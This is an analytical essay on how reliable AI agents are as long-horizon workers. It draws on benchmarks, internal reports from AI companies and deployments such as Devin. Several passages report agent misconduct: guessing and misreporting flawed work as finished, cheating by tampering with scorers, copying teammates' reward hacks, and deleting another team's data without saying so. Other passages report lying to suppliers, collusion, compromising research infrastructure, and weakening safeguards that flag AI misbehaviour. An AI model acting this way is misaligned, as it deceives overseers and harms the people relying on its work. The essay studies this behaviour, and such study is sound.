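In Ord's first model, every error is fatal, but in most jobs people notice mistakes, such as a total that looks wrong, and go back to fix them. If any uncorrected error is fatal, an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and corrects none of them completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of 100-step projects. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step and it completes 90%. Better self-checking could therefore improve reliability on long projects very quickly, even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

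People may already have this advantage. In METR's original data, they completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people were better at repairing earlier failures, though he noted that mixing the results of stronger and weaker people would produce a similar pattern.

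An agent with a 40-hour half-life has an 87% chance of getting an eight-hour day's work right, but would fail a three-week project seven times out of eight. If a manager also checked its work every evening and had it repeat the bad days, it would finish the project in about 17 working days. This assumes that the manager spots every error the same day and that the agent has a fresh chance on each repeat. The second assumption is doubtful, since METR's runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail. The agent also wouldn't be working independently, because the manager would have to inspect its work at least 15 times and sometimes send it back.

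### Succeeding on every attempt

An agent with an average success rate of 50% might always succeed on half its tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might succeed about half the time on each task. Researchers distinguish these cases by running each task several times. Pass@k counts a task if the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, while pass^k counts it only if the agent succeeds on all k. Pass@k may be the right measure for an inventor, who can use one success in 20 attempts, but pass^k is more relevant to payroll, which has to be done correctly every time.

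The stricter measure, success on every repeated attempt at a task, comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which the agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or online shop, looks up and changes orders or bookings, and has to follow company rules on matters such as refunds. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

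*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests much newer models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only an estimated 17.6% every time. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86.8% at least once and 22.0% every time. Claude Opus 5 was the most dependable, completing 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%.

Astra's result is more encouraging than it looks. It averaged 58.3% on a single attempt, so about four-fifths of its successes were on tasks it could do every time. An employer could assign it only those tasks, but a drop-in worker is supposed to do the whole job, including the half that Astra can't do reliably.

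The list of safe tasks may also not last. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is an aggregate, which can hide changes in individual tasks. A new version of a model could keep the same score while becoming more reliable at invoices and less reliable at refunds. The employer would have to retest every task after each update, which it doesn't have to do with its staff.

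Some failures persist across repeated attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage analysis in which the agent has to decide at certain points whether to go ahead, stop or divert. Of the 13 agents tested on the "divert" tasks, 11 had no task on which they made every decision correctly in all three attempts. The best agent did this on 11% of the tasks. Changing course when the evidence calls for it is a large part of working unsupervised.

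*Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an earlier analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. It was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which would reduce a 40-hour horizon to about 17 hours. Ord's original model would predict a fourfold reduction, to 10 hours, if all tasks of a given length were equally hard.

### Guessing and cheating

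When an agent hides a failure, the employer can lose much more time than if the agent had reported it, because colleagues build on the work before anyone notices.

Guessing is the most common way to hide a failure. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis tested leading models on factual questions and measured how often each model guessed instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

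These rates are shares of the questions a model can't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answered 80% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 12% overall. An agent can also often look a fact up, but it will do so only if it detects that it lacks the answer, and a high guessing rate suggests that it often won't.

Cheating rates vary even more widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios and counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal,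 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

Even a 0.8% chance of cheating adds up in a permanent job. If that chance stayed the same each time, an agent that met 100 situations like those in the test would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Many employees cut corners too, but a company that runs thousands of copies of one model has the same weakness in all of them.

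GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test but had the highest guessing rate in the range above. An employer therefore can't test an agent for one kind of dishonesty and assume it is free of the other.

Asking an agent what it did is of limited use. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer security tasks, and all five took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked them afterwards, the models admitted doing wrong less than half the time. The models may cheat more on security tasks than in accounting, because security tasks reward finding ways around obstacles, but it is worrying in any job that they so often fail to admit it.

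### Copying a teammate's cheat

Companies increasingly run agents in groups that share messages and records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one member of such a group cheats, using 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

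Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw this, 94% cheated too, including models that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where cheating recurred in 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

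In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This matters for plans to divide long projects among many agents. In Ord's model, errors are independent, so one agent's failure does not make an agent working on a separate piece more likely to fail. If agents copy each other's shortcuts, one bad submission can spoil many pieces. Vaid's results suggest removing cheating submissions from the shared record, since agents that can still read them may copy them even when they are marked as rejected.

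### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Most of these tests are short. The tasks in τ-bench take minutes, and even METR's longest rarely take a person more than a week. The company Andon Labs has tested agents over much longer periods by having them run businesses.

The first simulation in *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had agents manage a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and some then went into what Petersson called "meltdown" loops on irrelevant matters, from which they rarely recovered. These failures didn't cluster around when the context window filled up, so a lack of memory was probably not the main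 cause.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to run and provides better tools for notes and reminders. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to overcharge it or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers close down, and customers demand refunds. The run ends if the agent can't pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

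By September 2026 the meltdowns had largely given way to steady management, at least among the top models. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs reports that the best models kept using their tools at a consistent rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse. Each run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, far more than a context window can hold.

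This is the best evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a goal for a very long time. It is weaker evidence about weeks of full-time work, because a vending machine doesn't need much attention. A run has 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about eight to 16 per simulated day. A bad week's orders also rarely ruin the rest of the year, whereas a poor design decision in the first week of a software project can make everything after it useless.

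Better business results have not always come with better conduct. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged about 21% less than the real prices. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes and refused most refunds. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the agent had the true price in its context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, so the count excludes lapses of memory.

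The instructions tell agents that only their final bank balance counts, which encourages unscrupulous tactics. But GPT-6 Astra made the most money without ever lying. Opus 5.5 behaved better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in one respect. In a version of the test where several agents compete, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

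### Shops with real customers

Real customers exposed weaknesses that the simulation had missed. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's report *Project Vend* describes how the agent sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discount codes to staff who asked for them, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. At one point it claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders in a blazer and tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run the shop.

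Newer models did better in the second phase later that year, helped by proper stock records and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

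An agent that can be persuaded to give away inventory is a liability in any job that involves strangers or money. This weakness has little to do with the length of the work, so a longer time horizon would not necessarily fix it. Most remote workers deal mainly with colleagues, who have less reason to trick them, but Anthropic's own staff talked the agent running their office shop into bad deals.

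Larger ventures have had mixed results. Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority to run it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong business, but that was after only two weeks, when curiosity alone might have drawn customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report that the shop had no customers, nothing useful on the shelves and growing losses.

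In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, agents come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. Eight of the first businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programs, had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. An agent that can keep a vending machine stocked for a year still seems to need someone else to decide what is worth selling. However, most people's first business ideas also fail, and a remote worker's employer would normally choose the product.

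## Agents at work inside AI companies

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the agents' tasks. AI companies also record what their own staff ask agents to do and how often the agents succeed. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. That rate had doubled since March, but these tasks are still much shorter than projects that take weeks.

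AI companies should be among the easiest places for agents to do useful work. *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* (Mink) points to these companies' early access to new models and large budgets for running them. Their staff also know how models tend to fail, and much of their work is code or experiments, which a program can often check. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's coding agent, while use at other organizations is lower and less even. An agent that can't do the work at OpenAI is unlikely to manage at an insurer, but success at OpenAI wouldn't show that an agent could do an insurer's work.

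AI companies are a less favorable setting for agents in one way, because AI research takes more judgment than most office work. An agent might fail as a researcher and still do well in accounting. But researchers can choose to delegate only the parts of their work that suit an agent, and the companies' success rates cover only the delegated work.

### An automated research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It used "intern" to mean a system that handles "well-defined research tasks" under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

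Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. The definition is also modest, because someone else has to define the tasks and direct the work, which lasts days. Aschenbrenner's remote worker completes weeks-long projects independently, so OpenAI could have built the intern it described and still be some way from a drop-in worker.

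Most of OpenAI's evidence was about how much its researchers used agents. The table compares those figures with the October figures, which come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |
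| Median agent use per researcher per day | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent use per day at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The dollar figures are what an outside customer would pay, not what the agents cost OpenAI. Some of the increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, which could produce a week's worth of human work or nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

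The decline in requests for help is better evidence that the agents were useful. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had replaced it. The agents apparently had, or could look up, a good deal of information about OpenAI's systems. This is some of the best evidence available on onboarding, although it comes from a company whose internal knowledge is largely in code and logs.

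OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they also did much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of their output. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

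They also had to keep the agents on course. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% alone. These tasks would take a person at most one working day, but the definition of an intern allows for tasks that take several days. Fortune (2026) reports that a few people were comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly.

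### How often an agent finishes alone

On 18 November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), which gave the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent review its researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a human, and judge whether the agent doing the task had succeeded. Nobody timed a person on these tasks. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success over time omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates are not directly comparable.

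AI classifiers can overrate work. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects accepted two to three times as much work as people did. Judging was easier for OpenAI's classifier, because it counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. But those tasks are probably more clear-cut than the rest. A researcher can tell whether a program runs, but may need months to learn whether a suggested research direction was good.

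Success also depended on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that, between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Monitoring tasks may be shorter, which would explain part of the difference. Serving code also has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to fit a large existing system. Being good at monitoring would not qualify an agent to replace someone hired to write serving code.

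OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. They could have learned to avoid jobs that agents do badly, which would make the improvement look larger than it was. They could also have become more ambitious, which would make it look smaller.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. Someone willing to make that trade expects six people with agents to be worth about as much as ten without, so each of the six would have to get about two-thirds more done (10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67). The trade was hypothetical and the answers were guesses about agents working for a team of people, so they don't show that agents could replace the whole team.

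In interviews, the researchers criticized the agents' judgment about research and complained of "AI slop", large quantities of poor output. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Planning may therefore be less safe from automation than its tiny share of the agents' output in August suggests.

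OpenAI has also had to change its systems to work with agents safely. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. Employers don't normally need to change their security systems for a new hire, so even the company that makes these agents has not found them simple to integrate.

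### What Google and Anthropic have disclosed

Google found much less change in the pace of its research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although agents were automating some components of the work with people still involved. Both findings can be true. If agents halve the time it takes to write code, but coding takes up only a fifth of a project's time, the project gets just 10% shorter.

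Agents appear to have taken over more of the work at Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a measure of how much of its research AI leads. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

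This is close to how a good junior colleague would behave. However, the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and Claude can lead a task while being supervised throughout. The 26% is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which counts only tasks that agents finished unaided.

METR got a closer look at Anthropic than outsiders usually do. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

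METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

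METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. The estimate did not come from an experiment, and METR thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible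 interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower than METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. It considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

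Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's assessment as a sign that AI might soon drive its own improvement, and noted that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. That would matter for the prediction because faster research would produce better agents sooner. But the doubled pace of research does not show that a drop-in researcher already exists, because a company can double its pace by giving each researcher a dozen agents to direct, even if none of those agents could do a whole job alone.

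### Minutes on real work, hours on benchmarks

Judging by METR's time horizons, the best agents should do much better at OpenAI than they do. On METR's curve, an agent that completes 50% of 40-hour tasks would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, compared with 46% at OpenAI. Naam compared METR's horizons with the OpenAI results at an 80% success rate.

| Company | 80% horizon on real work | Benchmark-based estimate | Ratio |
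|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 minutes | About 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | About 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 |

Naam began the benchmark-based estimates by converting each model's ECI score into a METR time horizon. He concluded that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do on the job, and that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80% horizon has risen so slowly.

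A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gives almost the same horizon. If the middle of each time range stands for the whole range (2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer ones), METR's curve can be drawn through the two October figures. The log-odds of success are −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, so they fall by 0.46 when the task doubles in length. The curve then crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives this comparison:

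| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

Naam's complaint about slow growth depends on the success rate he chose. At a 50% success rate, the horizon grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's, which has recently doubled every 3.6 months. At 80% it barely grew, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% horizons are also less certain because they lie far below the two-to-eight-hour range that the figures cover. An agent might already complete 80% or more of half-hour jobs even though the curve puts it below that.

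The 50% horizon is still low, at 2.2 hours. If it doubled every five months, it would take 26 months to reach 80 hours, the shortest time Aschenbrenner's "weeks" could mean. That would be around December 2028, compared with March 2027 on METR's tasks.

One reply to Naam is that people delegate harder work as agents improve. Some evidence for this comes from outside OpenAI, where Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Comparing tasks of the same length removes only part of this effect, because researchers may also start to delegate four-hour tasks with vaguer instructions. The reply is a good reason to distrust the slow growth, but it is a weaker explanation for why the agents failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks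 in October, since researchers wanted those tasks done.

Some requests are also impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the bug is in somebody else's system, or for an experiment that can't work. No agent could reach 80% if more than a fifth of its tasks were like this. METR's tasks, by contrast, are meant to be solvable. Suppose one in five of OpenAI's requests was impossible. Agents would then have completed 57.5% of the possible shorter tasks and about 44% of the possible longer ones, and the same curve would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16. The gap would shrink from 33 times to about 12, which is still large, and one in five is a high share to assume. Employers would also expect an employee to notice and report an impossible request, but OpenAI's measure might count an agent that did so as having failed.

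Naam's critics also questioned the use of the ECI. The six- and nine-hour figures come from converting one score into another, not from measuring how long agents worked successfully, and METR's 80% horizons are themselves estimated from a fitted curve. This objection is strongest against the largest ratios in Naam's essay, which use a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, but METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon of only about eight hours. Eight hours is between the two estimates in the table, however, so the conversion probably isn't the main reason for the smaller ratios. Even without the ECI, METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data.

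A difference in whose time is measured could explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long these insiders would take, and insiders work three times as fast as newcomers, a three-hour task at OpenAI would count as nine hours at METR. Correcting for this and for the impossible requests would cut the gap to about a factor of four. Both corrections are guesses, and the classifier could have overestimated human times instead.

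Some critics thought Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The amount of work Claude leads is consistent with this, but neither Anthropic's index nor METR's assessment gives a public success rate by task length. Naam called Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

The size of the remaining gap affects the date. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months but trail METR's by a factor of four, they are about seven months behind, and an 80% horizon of two work weeks arrives around June 2028 instead of November 2027. If they trail by a factor of 33, they are 18 months behind, and the date is May 2029.

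## Agents deployed in ordinary companies

By late 2026, employers could buy agents that closely resembled Aschenbrenner's description. They have their own accounts, answer messages in Slack, keep track of a project from week to week and submit code for colleagues to review. Large companies use them widely, mostly to make their existing engineers more productive. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models. It found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI, which drop-in workers were supposed to make unnecessary.

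### What employers can buy

The first such product was Devin, an agent for software teams that the start-up Cognition introduced in March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner cited it as a glimpse of the remote worker. An employee assigns Devin a task by tagging it in a Slack or Teams thread. According to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Devin then reads the thread, writes the code, tests it on a virtual computer and keeps working until a pull request is ready to merge. It can also split a large task among several agents and report back.

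In November 2026 Cognition added Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents on projects that last days or weeks. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who wants an Android version of an iPhone app. The Bot divides the work among the agents and updates the Android app whenever the iPhone version changes. Dots and Duet can also run teams of coding agents, but they are general-purpose products.

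The "weeks" here are calendar weeks, while those in Aschenbrenner's prediction are weeks of human work. A Bot that maintains an app for six weeks, each week making changes that would take a person an hour, has done less than one day of human work.

OpenAI's Frontier, launched in February 2026, is a platform for large organizations that want agents in many departments. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reports that the platform gives each agent an identity with explicit permissions, connects it to customer records, support tickets and internal apps, and helps it learn from feedback. OpenAI compares this to onboarding a person, and lists HP, Intuit, Oracle and State Farm among the customers. It also argues that companies are now held back by how they build and run agents rather than by the models' intelligence. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument because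 it was selling a solution, but the argument fits poorly with the theory that smarter models would need little integration.

Other sellers offer agents by job title. Mitchell (2026), in *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*, describes "Digital Direct Reports", which a Boston company offers for project management, executive support, software engineering, recruitment and data work. Each agent has one role and works in the business software that staff already use. The range of roles is about as broad as the prediction, but a job title is little evidence that an agent can do the job.

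Personal agents, by contrast, reach companies through employees who already use them at home. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and that OpenAI had just opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) describes people using such agents at work for repetitive jobs, such as finding overdue invoices or going through bug reports. Users can teach some of these agents to operate an old web application by showing them how.

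Personal agents have spread quickly. Lorica cites monitoring data from a security company, which detected Meta's agent, Muse, handling corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks, helped by its launch inside ChatGPT. A company may count even if only one employee uses an agent, so the share of employees using them could be far smaller. Nobody had to redesign a workflow to start using these agents. They come closest to being drop-in workers, but they mostly do small tasks, often without the IT department's approval.

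### Putting a Devin Bot to work

In Cognition's account, relayed by Shao, a customer's administrator first decides which code repositories and tools a Devin Bot can use, and which changes it can make without approval. The Bot runs on a separate cloud computer, away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. Network controls are meant to stop it from sending data where it shouldn't, even if it follows malicious instructions hidden in something it reads.

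The Bot then joins the team's Slack as a member. Engineers explain which results matter most, how the team tracks its projects and how often they want to hear from it. Cognition says the Bot remembers context across weeks. This onboarding resembles a new hire's first day, but it doesn't show how well the Bot learns the job after that.

Several colleagues can assign work to the same Bot through Slack or iMessage. It picks a suitable model for each part of the project, using cheaper ones for routine code. The customer can set a budget for the Bot and compare what it spends with what it delivers. An engineer can check the result by reviewing the code and asking for a video of the Bot testing its work.

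The Bot contacts a person if it gets stuck or needs a decision, but this helps only with problems it detects. In Artificial Analysis's office tests, agents usually reported flawed work as finished. A reviewer who catches such a mistake can reject the pull request or ask for changes, as with a colleague's code. If the reviewer misses it, the team has to find and undo the change after it has reached customers.

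A software team needs little more preparation for an agent than for a new contractor, because it already has repositories and automatic tests, and its members review each other's work. A claims department usually has no equivalent of a pull request, which holds each proposed change for approval and makes it easy to reverse.

Even in software, a large rollout takes help. The consulting firm McKinsey agreed in November 2026 to sell the coding agent Devin with its maker, Cognition. Dina (2026), in *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies*, quotes McKinsey as saying that it is "a completely different thing to scale it across 2,000 developers". McKinsey has a commercial interest in saying so, but customers would have little reason to pay for its advice if 2,000 developers could start using the agent as easily as one.

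Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, expects people to need more ways to direct agents and inspect their work as models improve, because there will be more to discuss. He compares this to engineers sharing a whiteboard. Wu has a commercial interest in this view, since Cognition sells software built around the models. But it describes how people now use Devin, Cognition's agent, better than the idea of an agent that works alone for weeks and delivers a finished project.

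### What happened at Devin's customers

Early outside tests were discouraging. Three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research lab, gave Devin 20 tasks and published the results in January 2025 as *Thoughts on a Month with Devin*. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. The researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict which tasks would work, so they could not give Devin only the ones it was good at.

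Citi started using Devin six months later, in July 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cognition CEO Projects Citi Could Save About $1.5 Billion in 2026* (2026). Shao reports that 14,000 of the bank's engineers now use it. On an earnings call in October 2026, Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said that Devin had made in-house development more efficient, so the bank had taken work back from outside suppliers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year. Her statement deserves more weight than a seller's case study because she has to answer to investors for it.

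The 30% saving does not account for the time Citi's own engineers now spend on work that vendors used to do. The $1.5 billion is Wu's projection for 2026, and Citi has not reported a saving of that size. Cognition (2026) also claims that Citi gets back more than 20 times what it spends. If that claim assumes a saving of $1.5 billion, Citi pays at most about $75 million a year, or $5,400 per engineer, which is a reasonable price for a powerful tool but very low for a worker.

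Citi's experience supports part of the prediction. A vendor's programmers are remote workers of a kind, who receive a specification and send back code, and Citi now needs fewer of them. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that nine of the 58 companies in Anthropic's study had also cut outsourcing of work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off. Contracted work is easier to hand to an agent than an employee's job is, because it already comes with a written brief.

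Most of the other numbers come from Cognition. Its *Building the Future of Software Engineering in Latin America* (2026) reports that the Brazilian bank Itaú moves old services to the programming language Java six times faster with Devin. The largest gain in its *Building in London* (2026) is at The Access Group, a software company that completed some migrations of old code up to 480 times faster, a rate that would cut a 40-hour job to five minutes.

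| Company | Use of Devin | Reported result | Who reported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | 14,000 engineers | 30% less spending on technology vendors | Citi's chief executive |
| Itaú | More than 75% of technology teams | Engineering gains of 20% to 30% across the bank | Cognition |
| The Access Group | More than 2,000 engineers, 250 products | Five times as many merged pull requests | Cognition |
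| Gap | Less than three months of use | Millions in sales saved from downtime | Cognition |

The gains on single tasks are much larger than the gains for a whole organization. If Itaú's entire improvement came from work that Devin made six times faster, that work would have taken up only 20% to 28% of the engineers' time before. A drop-in engineer would also have to speed up the other 72% to 80%.

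Merged pull requests are a weak measure of output, because an agent may submit many small changes where a person would submit one large one. Pull requests also take time to review. If The Access Group's engineers had spent a tenth of their time on reviews, five times as many reviews of the same length would take half of it. Other coding tools may also have contributed to the increase, and Cognition writes only that Devin contributed to it.

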